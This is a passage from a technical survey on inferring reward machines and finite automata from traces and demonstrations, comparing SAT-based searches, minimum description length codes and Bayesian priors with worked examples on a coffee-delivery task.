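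The alternative is to list all the smallest machines, as Ulyantsev and colleagues do for DFAs. A simple method is to add a constraint that excludes the machine just found and run the solver again, repeating until it finds no more. Without symmetry breaking, the list would fill up with renamed copies. On the coffee sample, Ulyantsev and colleagues' convention that unused transitions loop back leaves two machines. In one, entering the office without coffee changes nothing, and in the other it counts as progress. Only the second machine accepts the trace *oo*, and an engineer would need to see both machines to know that this trace is worth testing.

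### Noisy rewards

All these searches require the machine to reproduce the sample exactly, and noise can make that impossible. Suppose two episodes both have the trace *co*, but the reward for delivering the coffee is 0.95 in one and 1.03 in the other. A deterministic machine must give both deliveries the same reward, so no machine of any size can fit the sample, and a search that keeps increasing *k* will never stop.

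Noise can also produce a machine that fits the rewards but has too many states. If *co* earns a reward of 0.95 and *cco* earns 1.03, a machine can fit both by distinguishing one visit to the coffee machine from two, but this requires an extra state that only reproduces the noise.

Corazza and colleagues deal with this by letting each transition output a probability distribution over rewards. The user supplies a bound ε on how far a reward can be from its mean, and the fourth constraint in the formula then requires only that the observed reward lie within ε of the transition's mean. With ε = 0.1, any mean between 0.93 and 1.05 fits both coffee deliveries, so the extra state is unnecessary. When a counterexample appears, the algorithm first tries to adjust the means without changing the machine's structure. If that fails, it searches for a new structure, again starting from one state.

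Corazza and colleagues prove that the learned machine's expected rewards converge to the true ones. They assume that noise does not hide real differences, meaning that two reward distributions have the same mean if a single interval of half-width ε can cover both. Without this assumption, a search for the fewest states might merge two task stages with slightly different mean rewards.

Corazza and colleagues tested the method on a mining task and a farming task, with ten runs of each algorithm. When the rewards were noisy, JIRP timed out on both tasks, and in the mining task it kept searching for larger machines. The new method learned an optimal policy in both. A simpler approach, which replays each counterexample and averages the rewards, was slower on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where the same episode rarely happens twice. Without noise, all three did equally well.

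### Noisy or missing events

Errors in the events are harder to handle because they change the trace itself. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments*, give a ten-square example in which faulty sensors report an office on three squares when only one of the offices is real. Entering the real office with coffee earns a reward and entering a false one doesn't, but the recorded events may be identical. No reward machine over those events can express the task, so the search may build ever larger machines without finding one that fits.

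Verginis and colleagues' agent keeps a probability for each event at each square, updates it with new sensor readings and uses the most probable labels. If these probabilities change enough, the agent discards the current machine, the action values and all counterexamples, and starts again. Verginis and colleagues also suggest capping the number of states and using the last valid machine if the search reaches the cap. This prevents an endless search, but the engineer has to know an upper limit on the size of the task, which the original method did not require.

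An engineer may have no event labels. Shehab and colleagues' 2026 SAT formulation makes the labelling function another unknown, so the solver infers it together with the machine from raw state trajectories. In the coffee task, the solver would have to determine which squares count as the coffee machine as well as what getting coffee does. This adds new ties, because swapping the names of two events throughout gives an equivalent solution, and a square that appears in no trajectory could have any label.

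Another approach is to stop requiring the machine to fit every trace. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, start from how reliable each sensor is. Suppose a sensor detects 90 per cent of trampled plants, gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of other steps, and the agent tramples a plant on one step in ten. By Bayes' rule, a detection then means only a 50 per cent chance that the agent really trampled a plant. The method turns such uncertainty into a finite penalty for each trace, and ILASP looks for the rules with the lowest score:

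score = length of the rules + total penalty of the traces they fail to cover.

The length is usually the number of conditions and conclusions in the rules. Parac and colleagues keep this objective in their 2026 version, which extends the method to continuous environments and trains the agent's policy with neural networks. Their agents performed about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember past events.

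The score makes learning possible when no machine fits every trace, but it can also discard a rare failure as if it were a sensor error. Suppose the rules for trampled plants would add five to the length, and each trace of such a failure adds a penalty of 1 if left unexplained. With three of these traces, the learner scores better by leaving them unexplained, but with six it scores better by adding the rules. An engineer who is certain of a trace can give it an infinite penalty, which forces the rules to cover it. For other traces, the result depends on how the penalties compare with the added length, so the search now requires tuning.

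## Counting bits instead of states

The score for noisy traces adds a number of conditions to a sum of penalties, so an engineer has to decide how many conditions one penalty is worth. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, avoids this choice by measuring both in bits. Imagine sending the sample to a colleague in two parts. The first part describes a machine, and the second contains whatever the colleague still needs to reconstruct the data from it. The best machine is the one that makes the whole message shortest, so the learner minimises

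L(machine) + L(data | machine),

where L is a length in bits. This is a two-part code. A complicated machine makes the first part long, and a machine that fits the data loosely makes the second part long.

### What a fourth state costs

The simplest code for a machine writes out its transition table. Each of the *kn* transitions names one of *n* states, which takes log₂ *n* bits, and each state needs one more bit to mark whether it accepts. The total is kn·log₂ *n* + *n* bits. With three events, this comes to 1 bit for one state, 8 for two, 17.3 for three and 28 for four. (The colleague also needs to know *n*, which adds a few bits that we ignore here.)

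These lengths can also be read as probabilities. An efficient code gives an item of probability *p* a length of −log₂ *p* bits, so a length of *L* bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L). A three-state machine takes 17.3 bits and a four-state machine takes 28, and this difference of 10.7 bits makes any particular three-state machine start out about 1,700 times as probable as any particular four-state one. The code gives the same total probability to each size, so this factor is the number of four-state tables divided by the number of three-state tables.

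*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata with Signed Examples* (Smiles, 2021) shows why the shortest message then identifies the most probable machine. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a machine given the data is proportional to P(machine) × P(data | machine). Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into the sum of two lengths, one for the machine and one for the data given the machine, so the machine that maximizes the product also minimizes the sum. However, a prior does not have to come from a code, and Bayesian learners often choose one directly.

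### Labelled traces

When every trace has a label, we can assume the colleague already has the traces and needs only the labels. A machine that fits the sample gives every label, so the second part of the message is empty and the rule is to choose the machine with the shortest description. Under the table code, machines with the same number of states have descriptions of the same length, so this means choosing a machine with the fewest states. The 1,458 machines that fit the coffee sample still tie, at 17.3 bits each.

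The two rules differ once the learner may return a machine that makes mistakes. Suppose there are 100 labelled traces and a three-state machine gets two of them wrong. The second part of the message must identify those two among 4,950 possible pairs, which takes 12.3 bits. A fourth state adds only 10.7 bits, so a four-state machine that fits every trace gives a shorter message. If only one trace is wrong, the correction takes 6.6 bits and the three-state machine gives the shorter message. Nobody has to set a penalty by hand, but a learner that sees a single episode with a trampled plant will still treat it as an error in the data.

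### Samples that contain only successes

Counting bits instead of states matters more when the learner sees only successful traces. Adriaans and Vitányi point out in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* that the fewest-states rule is then trivial, since a one-state machine that accepts everything always fits. A two-part code can reject this one-state machine because the machine accepts so many traces that identifying the observed ones takes too many bits. If a machine accepts *N* traces up to some length limit, all equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ *N* bits.

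Suppose traces in the coffee task have at most two events. There are 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 such traces, and *co* is the only success. The machine that accepts everything takes 1 bit plus 3.7 bits for each trace in the sample. A four-state machine that accepts only *co* takes 28 bits for any number of traces. After seven successes the totals are 26.9 and 28 bits, and from the eighth success on the four-state machine has the smaller total.

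Those are not the only candidates, though. The table adds the best machines with two and three states.

| Machine | Bits for the machine | Traces accepted, up to two events | Bits per success | Shortest message for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 1 | all 13 | 3.7 | 1 to 3 successes |
| Two states | 8 | *o*, *co*, *do* | 1.6 | 4 or 5 successes |
| Three states | 17.3 | *co* | 0 | 6 or more successes |
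| Four states | 28 | *co* | 0 | never |

The four-state machine never wins because three states are enough to single out *co* among such short traces. A dead state becomes worthwhile only with longer traces. Suppose traces can have up to three events and the sample contains all six successes of the intended machine (*co*, *cco*, *oco*, *coc*, *coo* and *cod*). The best three-state machine accepts these and also *dco*, a delivery after trampling a plant. It takes 10.7 fewer bits to describe but needs log₂(7/6), or about 0.22, more bits per trace, so the intended machine wins from the 49th success on. With traces of up to four events, the intended machine accepts 24 traces and the three-state machine 33, and the intended machine wins from the 24th success on.

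The learner has inferred, without any examples of failure, that the agent must not trample a plant before the delivery. If trampling a plant before then did not matter, some of the successes would have included it.

This reasoning assumes that the traces are independent draws and that all accepted traces are equally likely. An agent's successes rarely meet either condition. If an agent has settled on one route and follows it 50 times, the code treats this as 50 pieces of evidence against every other route, although the agent may never have tried the others. To correct for this, the second part of the code needs a model of how the agent chooses its actions.

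### Message length for automata

Jorma Rissanen introduced both MDL and the two-part code in 1978. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, list minimum message length, which Wallace and Boulton published in 1968, among MDL's precursors and alternatives. The two principles have much in common, but according to *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, MDL uses one universal prior, whereas minimum message length lets the user choose a suitable prior for each problem.

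Neither approach fully settles how to encode a machine. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes the code for the data as principled, because its lengths follow from the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the data. It finds no clear guidelines for encoding the hypotheses. Any code for them leads to a consistent criterion with enough data, but a robot with two demonstrations has far too little.

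Message length came into the study of automata as a way to choose among machines of different sizes. In 1976 Gaines ranked machines by their number of states and by how well they fitted the data. This produced a list of the best machines of each size, but no formal way to choose among them. In 1983 Wallace and Georgeff provided one by converting both measures into a single message length. Their method still required a search through every possible machine.

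*Efficient Induction of Finite State Automata* (Collins and Oliver, 2013; first presented in 1997) removed that requirement. Its machines are probabilistic, so each transition has a probability as well as a target, and the method learns them from positive examples alone. The search builds a machine one transition at a time. Adding a transition or a state can only lengthen the message, so once a partial machine's message is longer than the best complete machine's, the search can discard every machine that extends it. In an example with seven short strings, there were 39,541,447 possible machines. The search found the best one and proved it optimal after examining 85 nodes, each of which took about as much work as examining one machine.

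Collins and Oliver saw finding a machine with the fewest states as a different kind of problem, one that involves no induction because the data imply a single smallest machine. The coffee sample is a counterexample, since 1,458 machines tie for the fewest states.

### Where a shorter message misleads

A learner usually approaches the shortest message in steps, for example by merging states. Adriaans and Vitányi show that a step can shorten the message and still lead to a worse machine. In their example, the sample contains half of the binary strings of a given length that have an even number of 1s. Suppose the length is ten and the sample is the first half in dictionary order, which is the 256 such strings that begin with 0. Their formulas give the following bit counts, leaving out the bits for the string length.

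| Machine accepts | States | Bits for the machine | Bits for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every string | 1 | 2 | 831 |
| Strings with an even number of 1s | 2 | 10 | 512 |
| Strings that begin with 0 and have an even number of 1s | 4 | 26 | 1 |
| The sample only, as a prefix tree | 768 | over 14,000 | 1 |

Moving from the prefix tree to the two-state machine shortens the message by more than 14,000 bits. But the two-state machine fits worse, because it accepts twice as many strings as the sample contains and doesn't encode the fact that the sampled strings all begin with 0. If the sample were a random half of the accepted strings, there would be no such pattern to encode, and the two machines would fit equally well.

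The four-state machine gives by far the shortest message in the table, and it also fits. This agrees with Adriaans and Vitányi's main positive result, that the machine with the shortest possible two-part code has almost the best fit available. But that machine is hard to find. Their general theory measures a machine by the shortest program that produces it, which no algorithm can compute in all cases, and a practical search may stop at a machine that is worse than one it has already passed. They accept that learners of this kind often work on real data, and attribute this to special properties of the languages or data.

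Smiles found two further problems with a different code, which adds the number of states, the bits needed to list the transitions, and the bits needed to trace each accepted string through the machine. Each time a string passes through a state with five outgoing transitions, the code adds log₂ 5 bits, or log₂ 6 if the string could also stop there. Because the sum covers only accepted strings, the machine with the shortest message can accept strings that it should reject. In one small example, such a machine has a total of 24.4 bits, while a machine consistent with all the labels has 26.85. A learner given rejected as well as accepted strings must therefore exclude inconsistent machines separately or include the rejected strings in the code.

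The other problem is that ties remain. Smiles uses five accepted strings, each a vowel followed by a consonant, and five rejected strings, each a single consonant. One two-state machine accepts a vowel followed by any number of consonants, and another accepts any number of vowel-consonant pairs. Both fit the examples and take 93 bits to describe, but the only strings they both accept are a single vowel followed by a single consonant.

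A three-state machine that accepts exactly one vowel and one consonant takes only 91 bits to describe. Smiles sets it aside because it offers no generalisation, but the machine does extend the five strings to all 25 possible pairs. A strict MDL learner would return this machine, so the tie at 93 bits is not for first place. The tie still shows that some very different tasks have the same description length.

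### Learning a task from two demonstrations

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues at Berkeley, 2021) applies the two-part idea to an agent that acts with a purpose. Its method, DISS, infers a DFA from unlabelled and possibly unfinished demonstrations. It starts from the idea that a good task automaton should make the demonstrator's behaviour unsurprising.

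The test environment is an 8 by 8 grid with red tiles for lava, blue for water, brown for drying and yellow for recharging. At each step, wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32. The true task is to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and an agent that gets wet must dry off before recharging. In one demonstration the agent goes straight to a recharging tile. In the other it slips into the water, detours to a drying tile and then goes to the recharging tile.

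DISS encodes a DFA by its number of states, its accepting states and the transitions that lead to a different state. Self-loops, where an event leaves the state unchanged, add no bits. The length is of order *m* log *n* for *m* listed transitions and *n* states.

In the coffee task, this would break the tie among the 1,458 machines. All of them need a transition on *c* out of the start and one on *o* out of "has coffee", but only the machine that ignores plants needs no others. The intended machine needs four listed transitions, two of which lead to the dead state. If each entry names a source, an event and a target, and each state again has one bit for acceptance, the machine that ignores plants takes 12.5 bits and the intended one takes 26.3. The gap is 13.8 bits, compared with 10.7 under the plain table.

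DISS then looks for the task with the lowest energy:

energy = size + θ × surprise.

The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that an agent pursuing the task would produce the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues set θ to 1. They measure size in bits but surprise in natural-log units, so this setting gives surprise somewhat less weight than a pure two-part code, which would need a θ of about 1.44.

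To calculate the surprise, DISS predicts how an agent with a given task would behave, using a maximum-entropy planner. This planner models an agent that favours better actions but does not always choose the best one. A finished path is worth λ if it satisfies the task and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of an action rises exponentially with the value the agent can expect after taking it, so a larger λ makes the agent more reliable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fix λ at 10.

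The search turns the demonstrations into labelled examples, in a loop:

1. A SAT solver lists the 20 smallest DFAs consistent with the labelled paths so far, and DISS picks one at random, favouring short ones.
2. The planner predicts how an agent with that task would act.
3. DISS finds a path whose label, if reversed, would make the demonstrations less surprising. It adds the path with the new label and repeats.

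For example, if the current DFA requires only that the agent avoid lava and recharge, the detour to the drying tile is surprising, because the agent could have gone straight from the water to the recharging tile. DISS labels the direct path as a failure, which makes the next DFA more likely to include a rule about drying. Every ten rounds, the search returns to one of the best tasks found so far, so that it can recover from a wrong guess.

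Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments. In the "monolithic" one, DISS received both demonstrations in full and could return any DFA over the four colours. In the "incremental" one, it received only the unfinished demonstration with the slip, along with the information that the task involved avoiding lava and recharging. In both experiments, they ignored blank tiles and merged repeated colours, which favours DFAs that do not count.

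DISS learned the drying rule in both experiments. In the incremental experiment, it found a probable DFA in fewer than six rounds. It also reached low-energy DFAs much sooner than two alternatives, one that listed DFAs by size and one that randomly chose where a new path should leave the demonstration.

The monolithic run also learned a dead state, which the true DFA uses to forbid lava. The energy dropped sharply when this happened, at about round 15. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues remark that their size-based sampler needed "quite a number of negative examples" before it proposed a dead state. In the coffee task, a dead state adds both a state and the transitions that lead to it, so the solver lists smaller machines first until enough negative examples have ruled them out. DISS had to generate these examples itself, since both demonstrations were successes.

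The learned DFAs still differed from the true one in what they accepted after certain tiles. On this grid, with a planning limit of 15 steps, these differences had almost no effect on what the agent would do. Many of the competing DFAs had exactly the same energy, so a longer search would not have separated them. Likewise, the agent's behavior can't show how the task treats a tile that appears nowhere on the grid.

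Changing the encoding did help with these demonstrations. In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with tasks written as several small DFAs that must all accept. This time DISS recovered the task exactly, as three DFAs, in about the same time and with fewer than 60 labelled examples.

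Their work also shows that description length can rank pairs of machines that state counts cannot. If one pair has three states in each machine and the other has two and four, neither pair is smaller when state counts are compared machine by machine. But exact recovery on one grid is weak evidence that the new code is better in general, because the code suits that task, which consists of separate rules.

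Another remedy is to ask about the cases that the demonstrations leave open. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model a written description of the task and asks it whether particular sequences of tiles are acceptable, allowing the answers yes, no or unsure. In the paper's running example, the description leaves out the drying rule, which the demonstrations imply. Neither the description nor the demonstrations alone were enough to find the correct DFA consistently. Allowing "unsure" improved the results, because without that option the model often guessed, and its guesses were built into the DFA.

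### Separating goals from mistakes

DISS explains behaviour with a task and a planner, but it searches only over tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the learner has to infer both. People forget things, plan badly and have systematic biases, so their actions do not always serve their goals. One might hope that the simplest combination of goal and planner is the right one.

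Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity is not enough. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy, and a pair (*p*, *R*) as compatible with a person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the learner knows π perfectly, so more observation cannot help. Three odd pairs are always compatible:

- a planner that produces π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere;
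- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does;
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The proof compares the lengths of the shortest programs that describe each pair. A short program can calculate π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the odd pairs. The shortest program for each odd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair. The same method shows that if (*p*, *R*) is compatible, so is (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* is the planner that does for any reward what *p* would do for its negative. These two pairs have almost the same description length, so choosing the simplest pair does not distinguish a person's goals from their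 exact opposite.

The result depends on a programming language in which these operations are short. The theorem would fail in a language that gave the true pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the true pair is much longer than the odd ones because it has to record the details of human bias. The problem of the reversed goal does not depend on this conjecture.

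That problem would affect DISS if it had to infer λ as well as the task. If we swap any DFA's accepting and rejecting states and change λ from 10 to −10, the value of a finished path falls from 10 to 0 if it satisfies the original task, and from 0 to −10 otherwise. Because every value falls by 10, the action probabilities and the surprise don't change. The swapped DFA has the same states and transitions, so its size can be the same too. In that case, an agent that competently avoids lava and one that incompetently seeks it would have equal energy.

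DISS avoids this by assuming that the demonstrator is a maximum-entropy planner with a fixed positive λ. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because observation alone cannot establish it. They also consider this one too strong for people, whose mistakes are often systematic. If somebody always takes a detour past a certain shelf on the way to the office out of habit, a learner that models only random mistakes will assign the detour a low probability. With enough repetitions, the shortest message will include the shelf in the task.

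## Bayesian priors over size and structure

If observation cannot settle everything, the engineer has to supply some of the assumptions. A description code buries them in its bit counts. A Bayesian learner states them as a probability distribution over machines, which other people can inspect and revise. After seeing the data, it ranks the machines by

P(size) × P(wiring | size) × P(data | wiring).

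The wiring covers where each transition leads and which states accept. If the machine is stochastic, its transitions also have probabilities. The last factor then averages over all their possible values, weighted by a third part of the prior. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood, or the evidence.

### What each part of the prior assumes

A prior over size might halve the probability with each extra state, and it need not cap the number of states. *Probabilistic Deterministic Infinite Automata*, by Pfau, Bartlett and Wood, presents a method that allows an unlimited number of states and predicts by averaging over many machines, with a bias towards those with few states.

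A prior over an automaton's structure can matter as much as a prior over its size. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward machines from an expert's behaviour, without seeing any rewards. They fix the number of states in advance, so their prior covers only transitions and rewards. Under this prior, each transition has a 3/5 chance of looping back to its own state and a 3/4 chance of giving no reward.

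In the coffee task with a three-state reward machine, a loop therefore has probability 3/5 and a move to any particular other state has probability 1/5. The machine that ignores plants has loops in two places where the intended machine moves to its final state. It is therefore 3 × 3 = 9 times as probable as the intended machine before the expert acts, although both machines have the same number of states.

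The third part of the prior covers the numerical parameters of a machine whose structure the learner already has. A plain DFA has no such parameters. Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, start from a machine whose rewards are symbols and infer the most likely values of those symbols from a few demonstrations. For transition probabilities, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which has the same effect as adding a few imaginary observations to the counts.

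### Merging states until the posterior stops rising

Stolcke and Omohundro, in *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars by Bayesian Model Merging*, used all these ingredients to learn hidden Markov models, which are probabilistic machines whose states the observer cannot see. Their learner begins with a separate path for every example, which memorises the data much as a prefix tree does. It then tries every merger of two states, makes the one that most increases the posterior probability of the structure, and repeats until no merger helps. It looks a few steps ahead to avoid stopping too early.

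The prior on a structure is proportional to e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits needed to list its transitions and outputs. The transition and output probabilities have Dirichlet priors, and the learner scores a structure by averaging over these probabilities.

One of their examples, rewritten with coffee events, has the two traces *co* and *coco*. The starting model gives each a probability of 1/2, so the data have a likelihood of 1/4. Some mergers remove a state without changing these probabilities. Another merger creates a loop, which lets the model generate any number of deliveries in a row. The loop lowers the likelihood because the model now gives some probability to unobserved traces. If the agent makes another delivery with probability *p*, the likelihood is p(1 − p)², which is at most 4/27. The smaller structure has a higher prior, which outweighs this modest loss. Merging further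 would lower the likelihood much more, so the search stops.

Stolcke and Omohundro compared merging with the standard Baum-Welch procedure, which fixes the number of states and adjusts the probabilities from a random start. On a few simple languages, merging reliably found the right structure, while Baum-Welch failed to find a reasonable one in more than half of the trials. On recorded pronunciations, the two methods predicted new data almost equally well, but the Baum-Welch models used about twice as many transitions. In a speech-understanding system, merged models that allowed several pronunciations of each word had a word error rate of 32.1 per cent, compared with 40.6 per cent for a system that allowed only one. Because the two systems also differed in the number of pronunciations allowed, the improvement does not isolate the effect of the prior.

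### Scoring every machine up to five states

Merging follows one path through the possible machines and may miss the best one. If there are few enough candidates, the learner can score them all. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (Strelioff and Crutchfield, 2013) does this for 36,660 probabilistic machines that generate sequences of 0s and 1s. Each machine has one to five states, none of them redundant.

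Their prior gives each machine a probability proportional to e^(−βn), where *n* is its number of states and β sets the strength of the penalty. For the transition probabilities they use a uniform prior. If a state produces a 0 on *a* visits and a 1 on *b* visits, averaging over its unknown probability gives

a! b! / (a + b + 1)!.

The evidence for a machine is the product of these terms over all states that can produce either symbol, averaged over the possible start states.

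The penalty applies to each machine, but the number of machines also grows with size. There are 1, 7, 78, 1,388 and 35,186 candidates with one to five states, respectively. With β = 0, the five-state machines have 96 per cent of the prior probability. With β = 2, each extra state divides a machine's prior probability by about seven, but the five-state machines together still have 63 per cent. With β = 4, the single one-state machine has 86 per cent.

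The number of tables for the coffee task grows even faster, by a factor of about 1,700 from three states to four and about 3,600 from four to five. This growth factor eventually exceeds any fixed penalty per state. An engineer can avoid the problem by giving each size a probability and then dividing it among the machines of that size.

Strelioff and Crutchfield used β = 4 in their main tests. One data source never produces two 0s in a row and needs two states. The correct machine had a probability of 78.7 per cent after 64 symbols and 99.998 per cent after 16,384. Checking only which machines fit the data would not have singled it out, since 6,225 of the candidates could still generate the full series of 131,072 symbols.

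The method did less well on a source that needs infinitely many states, which was not among the candidates. After 16,384 symbols, the most probable machine had five states and a probability of only 8.63 per cent, and four others were almost as probable. The low probability is a useful warning that a learner returning only the best machine would not have given.

### Does averaging favour small machines by itself?

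People often say that Bayesian inference has a built-in Occam's razor, which favours small models even when the prior does not. The coffee sample is a simple test of this claim. Suppose every size has the same probability, divided equally among all combinations of transition table and accepting set of that size. The evidence for a size is then the fraction of its combinations that fit the four labelled traces.

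Only three transitions affect the fit: the start state's transitions on *c* and *o*, and the transition on *o* from the state that *c* leads to. With three states, these transitions and the accepting set have 27 × 8 = 216 possible combinations, four of which fit the sample. The last two columns below give the probability of each size given the sample, with a limit of five states.

| States | Combinations that fit | Share | Equal prior on sizes | Prior halves with each state |
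|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 4 of 216 | 1.85% | 22% | 44% |
| 4 | 30 of 1,024 | 2.93% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 144 of 4,000 | 3.60% | 43% | 21% |

The data favour larger machines, because the share of *n*-state machines that fit the sample, (n − 1)(n − 2)(n + 1)/(16n³), keeps rising as *n* grows. In a very large random machine, the four traces almost always end in four different states. Each state accepts or rejects with equal probability, so all four labels are correct with probability 1/16. A small machine often sends two traces with different labels to the same state, and then it cannot fit. Any preference for three states on this sample must therefore come from the prior on size. A mild prior is enough, since three states beat four if the prior makes them more than 1.58 times as probable.

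The result does not depend on the redundant copies of smaller tasks that larger tables include. If we count each task once, at its smallest size, 1,458 of the 41,928 three-state tasks fit (3.5 per cent), as do 1,047,044 of the 26,617,614 four-state tasks (3.9 per cent).

The most probable size also differs from the size of the most probable machine. The table code in "Counting bits instead of states" implies equal probability for each size, so any one three-state table again starts out about 1,700 times as probable as any one four-state table. But 7,864,320 four-state tables fit the sample and only 2,916 three-state tables do, a ratio of about 2,700 to 1, which more than makes up for that difference. A learner that returns the single most probable table, or equivalently the one with the shortest message, therefore picks a three-state table, while a learner that adds up the probabilities of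 all the tables of each size finds that four states are more likely than three.

### When the penalty does appear

A longer sample can reverse the result. A very large random machine labels *m* different traces correctly with a probability of about 2^(−m), which halves with each new trace. If some three-state task fits all the labels, two of the 157,464 three-state tables describe it, one for each way of naming the two states other than the start state, so the evidence for three states is always at least 1 in 78,732. From the seventeenth trace on, this is higher than the probability for very large machines.

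The advantage of three states over four stays small. Suppose the true task is to deliver coffee and plants do not matter, and the traces eventually rule out every other task with up to four states. Two of the three-state tables describe this task, as do 1,248 of the far more numerous four-state tables. Three states then end up 2.7 times as probable as four, and more data cannot increase this factor because the remaining three-state and four-state tables all describe the same task.

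In a stochastic machine, the penalty can keep growing with more visits. Suppose a coffee machine works on a random half of an agent's visits. One model has a single state with an unknown probability of success, and another alternates between two states, each with its own unknown probability. If there are 20 visits, and five of the ten visits in each state of the second model succeed, the formula above gives 1/3,879,876 for the first model and 1/7,683,984 for the second, which favors the simpler model by a factor of about 2. With 200 visits in the same proportions the factor is 5.7, and it keeps growing roughly with the square root of the number of visits.

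The second model loses because it spreads its prior over pairs of probabilities, most of which imply a difference between the two states that the data do not show. Stolcke and Omohundro call this penalty the Occam factor. It depends on the number of unknown probabilities, which need not rise with the number of states. Strelioff and Crutchfield note that a machine with many states but few branches has few parameters to estimate, and may get a high probability from a short series. A DFA is the extreme case, with no unknown probabilities.

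Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, show how quickly data can overcome the penalty. In one simulated environment, a T-maze, the agent sees a left or right cue and then chooses at each step whether to wait or run down a corridor. Running reveals the cue again. The true model has three states and stores the cue, while the alternative has one state and represents every observation as random. With two episodes, the evidence favoured the one-state model in 7 of 12 runs. With ten episodes, it did so in only 1 of 48 runs across four environments.

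### Priors over task formulas

An engineer can also write a task as a formula in temporal logic, which describes how events must follow one another. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) infer such formulas from examples of people or robots doing the task. The inferred formulas were over 90 per cent similar to the true ones, both in an artificial domain and in a real table-setting task.

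A later paper, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), describes the template behind the model, in which a formula combines conditions that must always hold, subtasks the agent must eventually complete, and rules about the order of those subtasks. The coffee task fits this template because the agent must never trample a plant, must eventually reach the office, and must get coffee first. The template is a strong prior because any task outside it has a probability of zero. For example, fetching two coffees in a row falls outside the template unless the engineer defines a separate event for the second coffee.

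The likelihood in this model favours restrictive formulas, as the two-part code does when the sample contains only successes. If each clause rules out half of the possible traces, adding the clause about plants doubles the probability of every demonstration that avoids them, so ten such demonstrations favour the longer formula by 1,024 to 1. Even with a prior that favoured the shorter formula by 100 to 1, the longer one would be about ten times as probable. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) extends the approach to labelled demonstrations, including unacceptable ones, and returns a distribution over formulas.

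*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) calculates the likelihood from a model of how the demonstrator acts, as DISS does, and searches for the formula with the highest product of prior and likelihood. Its test uses the same lava-and-recharging task as the DISS experiments, with a limit of ten steps. The learner receives six unlabelled demonstrations, one of which fails because the agent keeps slipping and runs out of time.

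Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared eight formulas by the natural logarithm of their likelihood, relative to a formula that accepts everything. The full task scored 27, the task without the lava rule scored 15, and a formula requiring only that the agent eventually recharge scored 5. The difference of 12 between the first two is a likelihood ratio of about 163,000, so the full task would be the most probable under almost any reasonable prior. But if the six demonstrations contributed equally, a single one would favour the full task by only about 7 to 1, and a preference for short formulas could easily reverse that. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia concede that they "largely ignored" how to set the prior, although they consider a good one essential for learning from one or two demonstrations.

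### Bayesian reward machines in 2026

Recent Bayesian work on reward machines mostly concerns uncertainty about events. In their survey, Murjani and Patel single out PI-GLS, a 2026 method by Zhu and colleagues that handles uncertain event labels and gives the agent a probability for each state of the reward machine. The 2026 method of Parac and colleagues also tracks such probabilities. At each step, it rewards the agent for any increase in the probability that the machine has reached its accepting state and subtracts any increase in the probability that it has reached its rejecting state. If a delivery raises the accepting probability from 0.2 to 0.7 and the rejecting probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the reward is 0.4. These probabilities describe how far the agent has got in a task, but not whether the learner has inferred the right task.

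Murjani and Patel do put a prior on the machines themselves, though for a broader class in which observations as well as rewards can depend on the past. For the T-maze, they list 229 possible wirings with up to three states and turn a description of the environment into a prior over them. A vague description, that history matters, leaves 179 wirings. A more specific description, that the machine remembers the cue and at least one of the remembering states is permanent, leaves 19 and makes the true wiring 12 times as probable as under a uniform prior. This helps most when there is little data.

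A wrong description could give the true wiring zero probability, and then no amount of data could recover it. Their remedy is to keep a small share ε of the probability for a uniform prior over all 229 wirings. With ε = 0.05, the true wiring keeps a probability of 1 in 4,580 even if the description rules it out. That is one-twentieth of its probability under the uniform prior, but enough for the data to recover it. An engineer who isn't sure that a task has at most four states could likewise reserve some probability for larger automata.

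### Priors chosen for convenience

One objection to these priors is that researchers often choose them to make the method work rather than from knowledge of the tasks. Stolcke and Omohundro assume that the parameters of different states are independent "for convenience". Strelioff and Crutchfield choose β = 4 because, with their set of machines, it makes the learner start with small structures and move to larger ones as data accumulate. Topper and colleagues began with a uniform prior and added the preference for loops and zero rewards because they found it useful.

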